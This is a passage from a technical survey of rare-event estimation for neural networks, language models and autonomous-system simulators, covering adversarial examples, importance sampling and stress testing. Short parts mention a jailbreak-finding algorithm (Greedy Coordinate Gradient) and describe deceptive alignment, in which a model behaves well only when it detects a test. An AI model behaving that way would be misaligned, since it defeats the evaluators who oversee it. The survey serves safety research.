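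Some attacks do not return a design point, since many limit the largest change to any single pixel instead of the Euclidean length, and some accept any error within an allowed distance. Because g contains a maximum, each wrong label can also have its own failure region, so a classifier with ten labels may have nine or more failure modes for one image. Even a perfect attack gives only a distance. As Tit and colleagues note, it does not show whether the adversarial example is isolated or belongs to a large set of errors, and only a large set makes failure under random noise likely.

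### Predicting the nearest error from the error rate

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the half-space formula in reverse. If a fraction μ of noisy copies of an image are misclassified and the errors fill a half-space, the nearest error is at distance

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, this gives a distance to the nearest error of d = 0.23. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is about 5.5 from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. In the half-space model, a 1% error rate is enough to explain why such small changes can fool a network that copes well with random noise, which surprised many researchers at the time.

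To test the formula, the researchers found the noise level at which each test image had an error rate of 1%. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves a ball of fixed radius. They tested ordinary networks, networks trained on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 network with *adversarial training*, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Some of the networks classified the much larger photographs in ImageNet. Most images were close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. Part of that gap may come from the attack, since PGD finds an error but cannot prove it is the nearest.

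The agreement is good evidence that the half-space model works at an error rate of 1%, where β is only 2.3. It is much weaker evidence that the model works at error rates of 10⁻⁷, where the boundary has to stay nearly flat much farther out.

The prediction can be far off for individual images. For a photograph of a panda with noise of σ = 0.08, the ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and a targeted attack, which aims for one chosen wrong label, found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack then found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024, or 0.3 standard deviations from the clean image. If the indri errors filled a half-space, they would make up 38% of all noisy copies. The targeted attack alone would have missed this region, and the distance of 0.024 alone is not enough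 to tell whether the region contributes much to the error rate.

The formula also shows that the distance d to the nearest error grows slowly as a network improves. Reducing the error rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ at the same noise level increases d by only 54%. The forum post *adversarial attacks and optimal control* uses large deviation theory to make the general point that as the probability of a random catastrophe falls exponentially, the difficulty of causing one deliberately, measured by the rate function, rises only linearly. For normal inputs, the rate function is β²/2.

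Ford and colleagues also give a result that needs no assumption about the network. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the error rate μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality for a half-space. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. β measures distance from the clean image, which the inequality does not limit. For example, if the errors were the 1% of noisy copies farthest from the clean image, the nearest error would be 5.7 away from it. For the five networks they tested, the measured median distances were already close to the bound, so increasing them much further would require lowering the error rate.

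This gives a useful check on defences against attacks. Some defences only flatten the network's scores, which makes the gradients vanish and the attack fail, much as HLRF fails on the beam when tanh compresses g. These defences do not move the failure boundary, so the error rate in random noise stays the same. The researchers found that measuring this error rate distinguishes them from defences that work.

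### Sampling around adversarial examples

An adversarial example can also serve as the centre of an importance sampling proposal. The analyst adds fresh noise to the adversarial image, runs the network, and weights each error by the usual ratio of densities. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, compared an attack-guided sampler of this kind with FORM, SORM and the cross-entropy method. They report accurate estimates for a variety of networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but acknowledge that the method depends on how effective the attack is and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs.

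The half-space formulas suggest why. Suppose σ = 0.1 and the nearest input that causes an error is at distance 0.5, so β = 5. Importance sampling centred at that point needs about 570 runs of the network for a relative standard error of 10%. If the attack instead returns a perturbation that is 10% too long, the number of runs depends on its direction. A perturbation that points in the right direction but goes too deep needs about 620 runs. One that ends on the boundary but off to one side needs about 127,000, because the sideways offset multiplies the second moment by 190. In either case, FORM with the longer distance would give about one-fifteenth of the true probability.

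A sideways error is harder to avoid when an image has more pixels. An ImageNet photograph at a common size has 150,528 pixel values, and an error of 0.01σ in each one multiplies the second moment by more than three million.

Thales' *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024) is a small software package that puts the correspondence into practice. It offers crude Monte Carlo, FORM and importance sampling for networks written in PyTorch, a common programming library. For FORM and importance sampling, the user can look for the most probable failure point with either a Newton search or an attack from Foolbox, a collection of adversarial attacks.

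Other methods do not need an adversarial attack. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation that works with any network and any input distribution. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, estimated failure rates of trained agents, such as simulated drivers, by learning which starting conditions were dangerous and sampling those more often. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) trains a neural network to supply the proposal distribution. Unlike Deep-PrAE, which gives only an upper bound, it estimates the failure probability itself. It needed 43 times fewer samples than crude Monte Carlo in one test, and more than 600 times fewer to estimate the error rate of a traffic-sign classifier.

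When the neural network is itself the system under test and not a surrogate, the guarantee from an exhaustive mixed-integer programming search for dominating points covers the real failure region. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* gives the misclassification of a perturbed input as one of its examples. The search is difficult to scale, however. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applies the approach to a very small MNIST classifier, with two layers of 20 units each, and still reports a "huge" number of dominating points.

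### Rare outputs of language models

A language model takes a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, for how likely it is to come next. Because the inputs are discrete, a sentence can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount and has no obvious distance from the origin.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the estimation problem for this case. They work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that studies how to make AI systems safe. Given an input distribution D and a target token t, they ask for the probability that t has the highest logit:

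p = P(M_t(x) > M_i(x) for all i ≠ t), with x drawn from D

Here M_i(x) is the logit of token i, and the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. Each of the eight input distributions has 21 to 34 tokens, drawn independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces random English words, and another produces tokens from Python code that always end with a colon. The most structured is a prompt of the form "A for American R for Return", with random words that begin with the right letters.

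The models were transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. To obtain reference values, the researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution. They picked 256 tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator was allowed 2¹⁶ = 65,536 model calls, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in crude Monte Carlo. The reference values are imprecise for the rarest tokens, because a token with p = 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² inputs, which makes the standard error nearly half of the estimate.

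### Sampling over tokens

Wu and Hilton's first estimator, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the probabilities of the tokens at each position separately. If pᵢ(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, the proposal is

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) exp(sᵢ(x)/T)

The score sᵢ(x) estimates how much token x at position i raises the target's logit, and the temperature T controls how strongly the proposal favours high scores. For example, when T = 1, a token with an original probability of 0.001 and a score 5 above all the others gets a probability of about 0.13. The ratio of the original probability to the new one contributes a factor of 0.0077 to the weight of any input with that token at that position.

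The score comes from a gradient. The model represents each token as a list of 48,262 numbers, all zero except for a single 1, and can therefore differentiate the logit with respect to every entry. The gradient approximates the effect of replacing one token with another. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with all scores at zero, so the proposal equals the original distribution.
2. Draw a batch of inputs from the proposal and average the gradients of the target's logit over them.
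3. Blend this average with those of earlier batches, giving older ones less weight, and use the result as the new scores.
4. Calculate an importance sampling estimate from the batch, then return to step 2 with the new proposal.

The final estimate is the average over all batches.

ITGIS is the method closest to importance sampling at the design point. Both multiply the original density by the exponential of a linear function, since the shifted normal density φₙ(u − u\*) is proportional to φₙ(u) exp(u\*·u). If the inputs were standard normal, ITGIS would settle on a normal proposal whose centre equals 1/T times the average gradient around it. The design point for F(u) ≥ z satisfies u\* = λ∇F(u\*), which is the same condition with λ in place of 1/T and a single gradient in place of an average. However, in a design-point search the constraint fixes λ, so the centre lies on the failure boundary,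 whereas T is a setting of the algorithm. ITGIS also raises only the target's logit and ignores the competing logits it has to exceed.

Because ITGIS treats positions separately, it cannot represent combinations. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are identical, no single token deserves a high score. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore uses the logit of the whole input:

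q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M_t(x)/T)

Sampling directly from this distribution is impossible, so MHIS takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position at random, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q. MHIS adapts its proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that *jailbreak* a model, or get around its safety training. The relationship to an attack is the same as for images, but MHIS has no central point. Its samples spread over whatever inputs give the target a high logit, and they can include several failure modes if the walk moves between them.

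Both methods must find inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be impossible to reverse. No feasible search would find an input with a given hash, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers.

### Extrapolating from the activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) needs no such input. It works with the model's last activations before the logits, a vector v of 512 numbers. The logits are linear functions of v, so the model outputs token t exactly when v satisfies one linear inequality for each rival token. In structural reliability terms, this is a parallel system with flat boundaries, and the failure region is convex.

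QLD first *whitens* the activations, shifting, rotating and rescaling them to have mean zero, unit variances and no correlations. Hasofer and Lind prepared their inputs in the same way. QLD then finds the shortest whitened vector for which the model outputs t. This vector is a design point in activation space, and because the region where the model outputs t is convex, the search cannot stop at the wrong local minimum.

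FORM would now convert the length of this vector into a probability with Φ. QLD uses only its direction. It splits each of n sampled activations into a part a along the direction and a remainder b, which is uncorrelated with a. It then treats the two parts as independent and combines every a with every b:

p̂ = (1/n²) × the number of pairs (i, j) for which a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ is in the failure region

With 65,536 samples there are 4.3 billion pairs. Suppose the target requires both an unusual a and an unusual b, each of which occurs in one input in 10,000. About six or seven samples have the unusual a and about as many have the unusual b, so about 43 pairs have both, and QLD can estimate a probability of 10⁻⁸ even if no sampled input produces the target. Sorting the values of a speeds up the count by removing the need to check every pair.

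Unlike FORM, the method therefore does not need normal activations or a boundary that matters along only one direction. But it assumes that a and b are independent, and it may count combinations that no real input produces.

The researchers also tried a simple baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference. It takes the target's logit minus the highest logit, estimates the mean and standard deviation of this gap from samples, and extrapolates a normal tail. This is close to Cornell's 1969 index, apart from some fitted constants.

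### Which estimator did best

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so an error by a factor of ten gives the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Since many estimates were zero, the researchers first adjusted the outputs of most methods with a fitted formula, p̂ → ap̂^c + b, choosing the constants to minimise the loss on other tokens.

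Both importance sampling methods outperformed QLD, and QLD outperformed the Gaussian baseline, which was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, perhaps because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. Results also varied considerably by input distribution, with MHIS doing well on the hexadecimal strings and the structured prompt, and ITGIS far ahead on Spanish text.

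Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods like QLD because developers could train a model to lower its estimated p. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause the bad output and train the model on them. QLD finds no such inputs, so lowering its estimate would be a new kind of training. This idea is reasonable, but their experiments did not test it, and the training might lower the estimate by breaking the independence assumption instead of making the model safer.

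### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the fitted formula. Its constants come from tokens whose true probabilities are known, and nobody would have such tokens in deployment. ITGIS and MHIS also often find no triggering input for the rarest targets and return exactly zero. The formula hides this serious weakness by turning the zero into b, a plausible small number.

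Their criticism of QLD is that it treats whitened quantities as independent. Whitening removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If a and b are each extreme in one input in 10,000 but never in the same one, QLD estimates the probability that both are extreme as 10⁻⁸, when it is actually zero. If they are always extreme together, the true probability is 10⁻⁴. The Nataf transformation has a similar weakness. Language-model activations have heavy tails and outliers that can survive whitening, which mainly led QLD to overestimate probabilities in Parulekar and Liu's experiments.

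Their own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), moves the splitting approach of Webb and colleagues from the inputs to the activations:

1. Fit a probability distribution with fairly heavy tails to the model's final activations, and draw a population of points from it.
2. Give each point a score that measures how close it is to producing the target, and set a threshold from the scores of the current population.
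3. Record the fraction of points above the threshold, discard the rest, and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move the points by random steps that keep them above the threshold, so that the copies spread out.
5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the points produce the target, then multiply the recorded fractions.

The random steps use a gradient, but a different one from a design-point search. If π is the fitted density, h a step size and ξ standard normal noise, the proposed move from x is

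x + h∇ln π(x) + √(2h) ξ

The gradient moves points towards typical activations, while the rising thresholds move them towards the target. An accept-or-reject rule corrects for the finite step size. The method doesn't require the probability of any input sequence or a gradient through the whole model. In its ideal form, splitting gives an unbiased estimate only for the fitted distribution. If real activations have a thinner or thicker tail than the fit, the estimate will be wrong however many points the analyst uses.

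Parulekar and Liu also propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has a parameter α that adjusts the penalty for underestimation. Setting α to 2 gives essentially the Itakura–Saito loss, while 1.5 gives equal penalties for overestimating and underestimating by the same factor. The table shows the penalty for an error by a factor of ten, leaving out the small correction that keeps the loss finite and scaling the result so that it does not depend on p.

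| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

The ranking changes with α. When the penalties are roughly equal, GA-AMLS beats the strongest earlier method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly ties with it on the two-layer model. When underestimation is penalized much more, QLD can perform better because its estimates tend to be too high. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an audit for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates. This makes sense if the method overestimates reliably, but for QLD this is only a tendency seen on small models. The same independence assumption can also make an estimate too low, so an auditor who needs a safe upper limit would want a proven bound.

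### When deployment inputs differ

Each of these probabilities is defined for a particular input distribution. Real users do not send random hexadecimal characters, and someone who wants a harmful output will look for an input that causes it, so one might ask why a probability of 10⁻⁹ under an artificial distribution matters.

Wu and Hilton reply that a widely used model may process far more inputs in deployment than in training. Across a billion independent inputs, an output with probability 10⁻⁹ has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. Inputs in deployment may also differ from those in training, by accident or because of an attacker, which can make rare behaviour common.

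How much more common failures become depends on how far the input distribution shifts. If no input becomes more than K times as likely, the failure probability cannot rise by more than a factor of K. This limit is of little use for long token sequences. If each of 30 independent tokens can become twice as likely, K is 2³⁰, about a billion, so the limit allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ to rise all the way to 1. For an image with β = 5, shifting the average noise by one standard deviation towards the design point makes errors about 110 times as frequent. The design point is more useful here than the probability alone because it shows which shift would do the most harm.

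The hardest case Wu and Hilton consider is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is being tested and behaves well only during tests. They suggest using an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. An estimator could then check whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on an input from that distribution. The definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that a harmless model could not meet it by accident.

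Failure probabilities in practice could be far smaller than any in these experiments. If the distribution picks each token uniformly from the 48,262 in the vocabulary, a behaviour triggered by two particular tokens in fixed positions has a probability of about 4×10⁻¹⁰, just below the tested range. With three tokens the probability is about 10⁻¹⁴, and with a particular 30-token sentence it is about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. A distribution that resembles real text would make plausible triggers much likelier, and Wu and Hilton propose using a second language model to generate such inputs. Their experiments do not test this, since all eight distributions draw tokens independently. They also study only single output tokens, which a developer could filter out, whereas the behaviour they worry about would involve long outputs or a series of actions in the world.

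## What a world model must provide

For the beam, failure has a simple formula, and the distributions of load and resistance come from measurements. An AI system that steers a truck or balances a power grid has no such formula or measured distributions, so an analyst who wants to estimate how often it causes harm needs a *world model*, a simulator that predicts how the system and its surroundings evolve. Engineers can write one by hand or train one on data.

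### Why safety proposals compute harm in a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that the most dangerous AI systems should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. Its scheme combines a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks the AI system against the specification inside the world model. Without a world model, a verifier can check only a system's outputs, but most harm lies in their consequences. For example, judging whether a two-degree steering command is safe requires a model that predicts where the truck will go.

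They consider testing insufficient because testers can miss a failure, conditions change after deployment, and a deceptive system might recognise the test. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but bridge engineers could measure their loads and materials, and much of what follows concerns harms for which nobody can make equivalent measurements.

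Several proposals use the probability of harm to block individual actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests a separate AI that estimates the probability that a proposed action leads to harm and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) treats harm as a yes-or-no event and seeks cautious bounds on its probability when the true world model is uncertain. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes withholding a prediction if it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more compared with doing nothing. Suppose doing nothing carries a risk of 10⁻⁶ and the rule blocks anything that doubles it. Telling the two risks apart by running simulations and counting harmful outcomes would take tens of millions of runs per decision, so a method that needs only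 hundreds would be very useful.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, supports work on such guarantees through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. One example of a specification in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 programme thesis by its director, Ammann, is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building general verification tools, because its director at the time expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default (interview with ARIA, 2025). It also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and put £22 million into eight projects on proving software and hardware secure. Existing projects on physical systems continue, and the thesis still lists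 power grids and transport as later targets. Design points suit these physical systems more naturally than software, since a proof about software usually involves neither random noise nor a distance from failure.

### Four requirements and a worked example

A design-point method makes four demands on a world model:

- All randomness enters as explicit inputs with a known density.
- A continuous *margin*, a signed number that plays the part of g, measures how far each run is from violating its specification.
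- The gradient of the margin with respect to the inputs is informative.
- The model is accurate for the rare runs that end near failure.

A small example satisfies all of them. The gap between two vehicles is 20 m, and in each of 100 time steps it changes by 0.5 m times a standard normal shock. After step k the gap is

d_k = 20 + 0.5(u₁ + … + u_k)

Consider first a collision at the last step, so that g = d₁₀₀. A run with every shock at zero gives g = 20. One backward pass through the simulation then gives the whole gradient, which is 0.5 for every shock, and the HLRF formula sets each shock to

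−20 × 0.5/(100 × 0.5²) = −0.4

The distance from the origin is β = 0.4 × √100 = 4. Because the boundary is flat, the failure probability is exactly p = Φ(−4) ≈ 3.2×10⁻⁵. The most likely collision is a steady drift of 0.2 m per step, with no unusually large shock. About a third of all shocks are below −0.4, but an average that low over 100 steps is rare.

A real collision can happen at any step. Each end time k has its own design point, with a shock of −40/k at every step up to k and zero afterwards, at distance β_k = 40/√k. This distance is 4 for the last step, 4.4 for step 81 and 5 for step 64. Adding the 100 probabilities gives 3.3×10⁻⁴, which is far too high because a gap that closes at one step has usually closed at several. Correcting for this overlap, as the mixture method for first-passage problems does, gives about 5×10⁻⁵. An analyst who looks only at the last step misses more than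 a third of the collisions.

### Noise with a known density

Many simulators draw random numbers internally, so an analyst cannot differentiate with respect to them or look up their density. Passing all the draws in as a list solves this, and the same list then always reproduces the same run. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) set up their tests this way in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. In one test, an F-16 autopilot should pull up before the aircraft hits the ground. They add noise to six measurements at each of 200 steps, which makes 1,200 inputs.

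The noise may depend on the situation. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) models a truck whose sensor error in the position of a vehicle x metres ahead has a standard deviation of 0.02x + 1 metres. The input can still be a standard normal u, which the simulator multiplies by the current standard deviation.

The density must also describe how errors at different times are related. Suppose the shocks to the gap have a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring steps, which fades geometrically as the steps get further apart. The standard deviation of the final gap rises from 5 m to 5.5 m, β falls to 3.62, and the probability of a collision at the last step rises to 1.5×10⁻⁴, more than four times the value for independent shocks. In a record of 100 steps, the standard error of a measured correlation is about 0.1,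 so an engineer could easily overlook a correlation this small.

### A continuous margin

A simulator that reports only "collision" or "no collision" gives the search nothing to follow. For the vehicles the gap is an obvious margin, but a realistic specification has several parts. Engineers often write it in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. Such a statement has a *robustness value*, which is positive if the run satisfies it and negative if the run violates it. "Always" becomes a minimum over time and "eventually" a maximum. "And" becomes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. For example, the requirement to stay more than 2 m from the car ahead and to slow to below 20 m/s at some time within the first ten seconds has the robustness value

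min{ min over all times (d − 2), max over the first 10 s (20 − v) }

This mixes metres with metres per second. Rescaling one part does not move the failure boundary, but it can change which part the search moves toward violating first.

Minima and maxima also have kinks, and the gap example shows that a kink can make a search return a badly wrong answer. For a collision at any step, the margin is the smallest of the 100 gaps. With every shock at zero, all 100 gaps tie at 20 m. If the software assigns the gradient to the first of the tied values, only the first shock has a nonzero gradient component, so HLRF sets that shock to −40 and the others to zero. All the gaps then tie again at zero, so the search stops and returns β = 40 instead of 4. This point still passes the two usual checks, because g is zero and the gradient is parallel to u.

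Running a separate search for each end time avoids the problem. So does a smooth minimum,

−(1/c) ln(e^(−cd₁) + … + e^(−cd₁₀₀))

which spreads the gradient over all the tied steps. It is never larger than the true minimum, and with c = 10 per metre it is at most 0.46 m smaller, so its error is on the cautious side.

### Contacts, faults and chaos

Gradients through a physical simulation are often misleading even when the software computes them correctly. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) studied this for robot controllers in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* In one of their examples, a ball is thrown towards a wall, and a tiny change in the throw can decide whether it clears the wall, so the distance it travels changes discontinuously.

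The gradient of an average outcome over random noise can be estimated by averaging the derivatives of individual runs or by using only their outcomes. If the outcome jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, the average changes smoothly as the noise shifts, but the derivative of every individual run is zero. Averaging the derivatives therefore gives zero, however many runs are used. The sample variance is also zero because every run gives the same derivative, so an analyst would think the wrong answer was very precise.

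Many simulators replace such jumps with steep ramps, which makes the derivative correct on average but hardly helps in practice. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the ramp a width of 0.001, about one run in 2,500 lands on the ramp, where the slope is 1,000. In 67% of batches of 1,000 runs, no run lands on the ramp and the estimate is again zero, although the true value at the threshold is 0.4. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". They propose blending the two estimates and limiting how much the blend can differ from the estimate that uses only outcomes.

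A design-point search differentiates one run at a time, so it does no averaging, but the same flat stretches and jumps can stop it. Collision avoidance is relatively easy because the distance between two vehicles is informative before they touch, and the simulation can end at first contact, so the search never has to differentiate through a crash. Walking robots and gripping hands are harder because they make and break contact throughout every run.

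Faults and other discrete events need separate treatment. Suppose that in one run out of 1,000 the brakes develop a fault that takes 15 m off the final gap. The remaining 5 m is one standard deviation, so 16% of these runs end in a collision. They add 1.6×10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, five times the contribution of the runs without a fault. An engineer can represent the fault with a standard normal input that triggers it when the input falls below −3.09. But the gradient with respect to that input is zero at the origin, so the search goes to the fault-free design point at distance 4 and misses the closer one with the fault, at distance 3.25.

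The analyst therefore has to list the discrete events, run a search for each, and add up the results, each weighted by its event's probability. Twenty possible faults give about a million combinations. Allowing at most two faults at a time reduces this to 211, but the number multiplies again if a fault can occur at any of 100 steps.

Chaos may also create a great many local design points, and a search will stop at whichever is nearby. The effect of an early shock on the final margin is a product of one factor for each later step. If a disturbance grows by 10% per step, a shock of 0.5 m becomes 6,900 m after 100 steps. Real vehicles do not end up that far apart, so the margin must stop following its initial slope at a much smaller shock. If the margin can vary by only 50 m, that slope is valid for less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

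Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, measured this growth in Brax, a differentiable physics simulator. They differentiated the performance of a controller for a four-legged robot and found that the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps, even though performance averaged over the randomness looked smooth. A simulation of discs packed into a box behaved similarly when the discs started in random positions. In such cases, an estimate that uses only the outcomes of runs, not their derivatives, can be more accurate, though it gets worse as the number of inputs grows. They add that systems are rarely chaotic everywhere. For example, a rigid-body simulation can be stable when there are no contacts, but the interesting regions are often unstable.

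Newer simulators reduce these problems but do not remove them. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) observes that most methods for training robots in simulation still avoid simulator gradients, which are wrong at contacts and zero while objects do not touch. As its title indicates, it combines hard contacts with softened gradients. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) describes a remaining trade-off, since gradients have low variance when the contact model is soft but high variance when it is stiff enough to be realistic. For neural networks that imitate physics, *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) reports that full gradients explode over long horizons in chaotic systems. Cutting the flow of gradients between steps limits this growth, but the resulting error increases with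 the square of the number of steps.

Softened gradients matter less for importance sampling than for FORM. An imprecise centre only means that importance sampling needs more runs, whereas FORM has no step that corrects a misplaced design point.

### Accuracy where data are scarce

A learned world model is differentiable throughout, so it suits a design-point search, but it is likely to be least reliable at the design point, which is rare by construction. In 10,000 recorded runs of the gap example, we would expect 0.5 collisions and only about 14 runs that end with a gap below 5 m. Those runs would contain very little information about how drivers react at close range, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods are "prone to being confidently incorrect in novel situations".

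Small model errors can greatly change the probability of failure. If the real gap shrinks by 0.02 m per step more than the model predicts, the final gap is 2 m smaller on average, β drops from 4 to 3.6, and collisions at the last step are five times as likely as the model predicts. A standard test would barely detect this error, because the typical one-step prediction error would rise only from 0.5 m to 0.5004 m. Yu (2026) likewise concludes in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since errors can pass from the model into decisions and persist when the model updates.

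The search can also exploit the model's errors, because it looks for the smallest change in the inputs that closes the gap, whether the cause is physics or a fitting error. Suppose a learned model has 900 additional inputs that have no real effect, but training has given each a spurious influence of 0.05 m, some positive and some negative. On random runs these errors largely cancel and shift the predicted final gap by only about 1.5 m either way. At the design point they all reduce the predicted gap. The model then gives β = 3.83 and p = 6.4×10⁻⁵, which is twice the true probability. If an engineer replayed the predicted collision in reality, the vehicles would still be 1.7 m apart. With more inputs or larger errors, the search could return little more than an adversarial example for the world model.

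It is sensible to replay the design point in a more faithful simulator or on a test track, and the result can go into the training data. The replay exposes false failures but not real failures that the model misses, a limitation that applies to any surrogate. Comparing several models helps if their predictions differ near the design point, but models trained on the same data may share the same errors.

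Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a set of causal models fully audited by human experts is at level 3, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics are at level 4. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that have a measurable error and that a computer can analyse formally. It cites early results for the separate parts, but combining them is still a research goal. A design-point search runs equally well on a level 1 or a level 4 model and reports β to the same number of decimals, so its output does not show how far the model can be trusted.

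### Searching for failures without gradients

Commercial driving software seldom provides gradients, so researchers at Stanford University have developed methods that search for failures using only runs of the system and their observed results. These methods still need explicit noise, a density and usually a margin.

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) trains an agent by reinforcement learning to choose the noise at each step. The reward is higher for likelier noise and includes a penalty if the run ends safely. For normal noise with fixed variance, the most likely failure is the design point, so AST is in effect a design-point search without gradients. It tends to converge on a single failure mode.

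Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues introduced *diffusion-based failure sampling* (DiFS) to find more of them. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples in many small steps. DiFS trains one to produce noise sequences with a requested margin, simulates them, keeps those with the lowest margins and trains again, lowering the threshold each time much as subset simulation does. For the F-16 autopilot, they compared each method's samples with 1,000 real failures from crude Monte Carlo. After training, 69% of DiFS samples were failures, and 98% of the real failures had a DiFS sample close by. With AST, 41% of samples were failures, but only 0.2% of the real failures had one close by. With the cross-entropy method, using a mixture of two normal distributions, 42% of samples were failures and 34% of the real failures had one close by.

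On a simulated moon lander with 400 inputs and a failure probability of 5.6×10⁻⁷, 67% of DiFS samples were failures, while the cross-entropy method found none. DiFS had a budget of 100,000 runs, while the reference sample took two billion runs, or 520 days of processor time. However, these tests measure how well DiFS reproduces the range of failures, not how well it estimates their probability.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) estimates the failure probability with SPAIS, a method that learns a normal proposal for the next shock that depends on the current state. In the gap example, with 100 steps left and a gap of 20 m, the most likely way to collide needs shocks of −0.4. If the gap is still 15 m halfway through, it needs shocks of −0.6, and a state-dependent proposal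 can make that adjustment. State dependence also lets one proposal cover two failure modes, by pushing a pendulum further to whichever side it already leans.

The table shows the average size of the error over ten trials, each with 50,000 runs.

| System | Failure probability | Crude Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0×10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9×10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 9% |
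| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2×10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 autopilot | 6.6×10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The cross-entropy proposal covered only one of the two directions in which the pendulum can fall. Its estimates were about half the true value, yet varied little between trials. SPAIS did as well as the test can measure, since the reference value comes from about 200 failures and is therefore uncertain by 7%.

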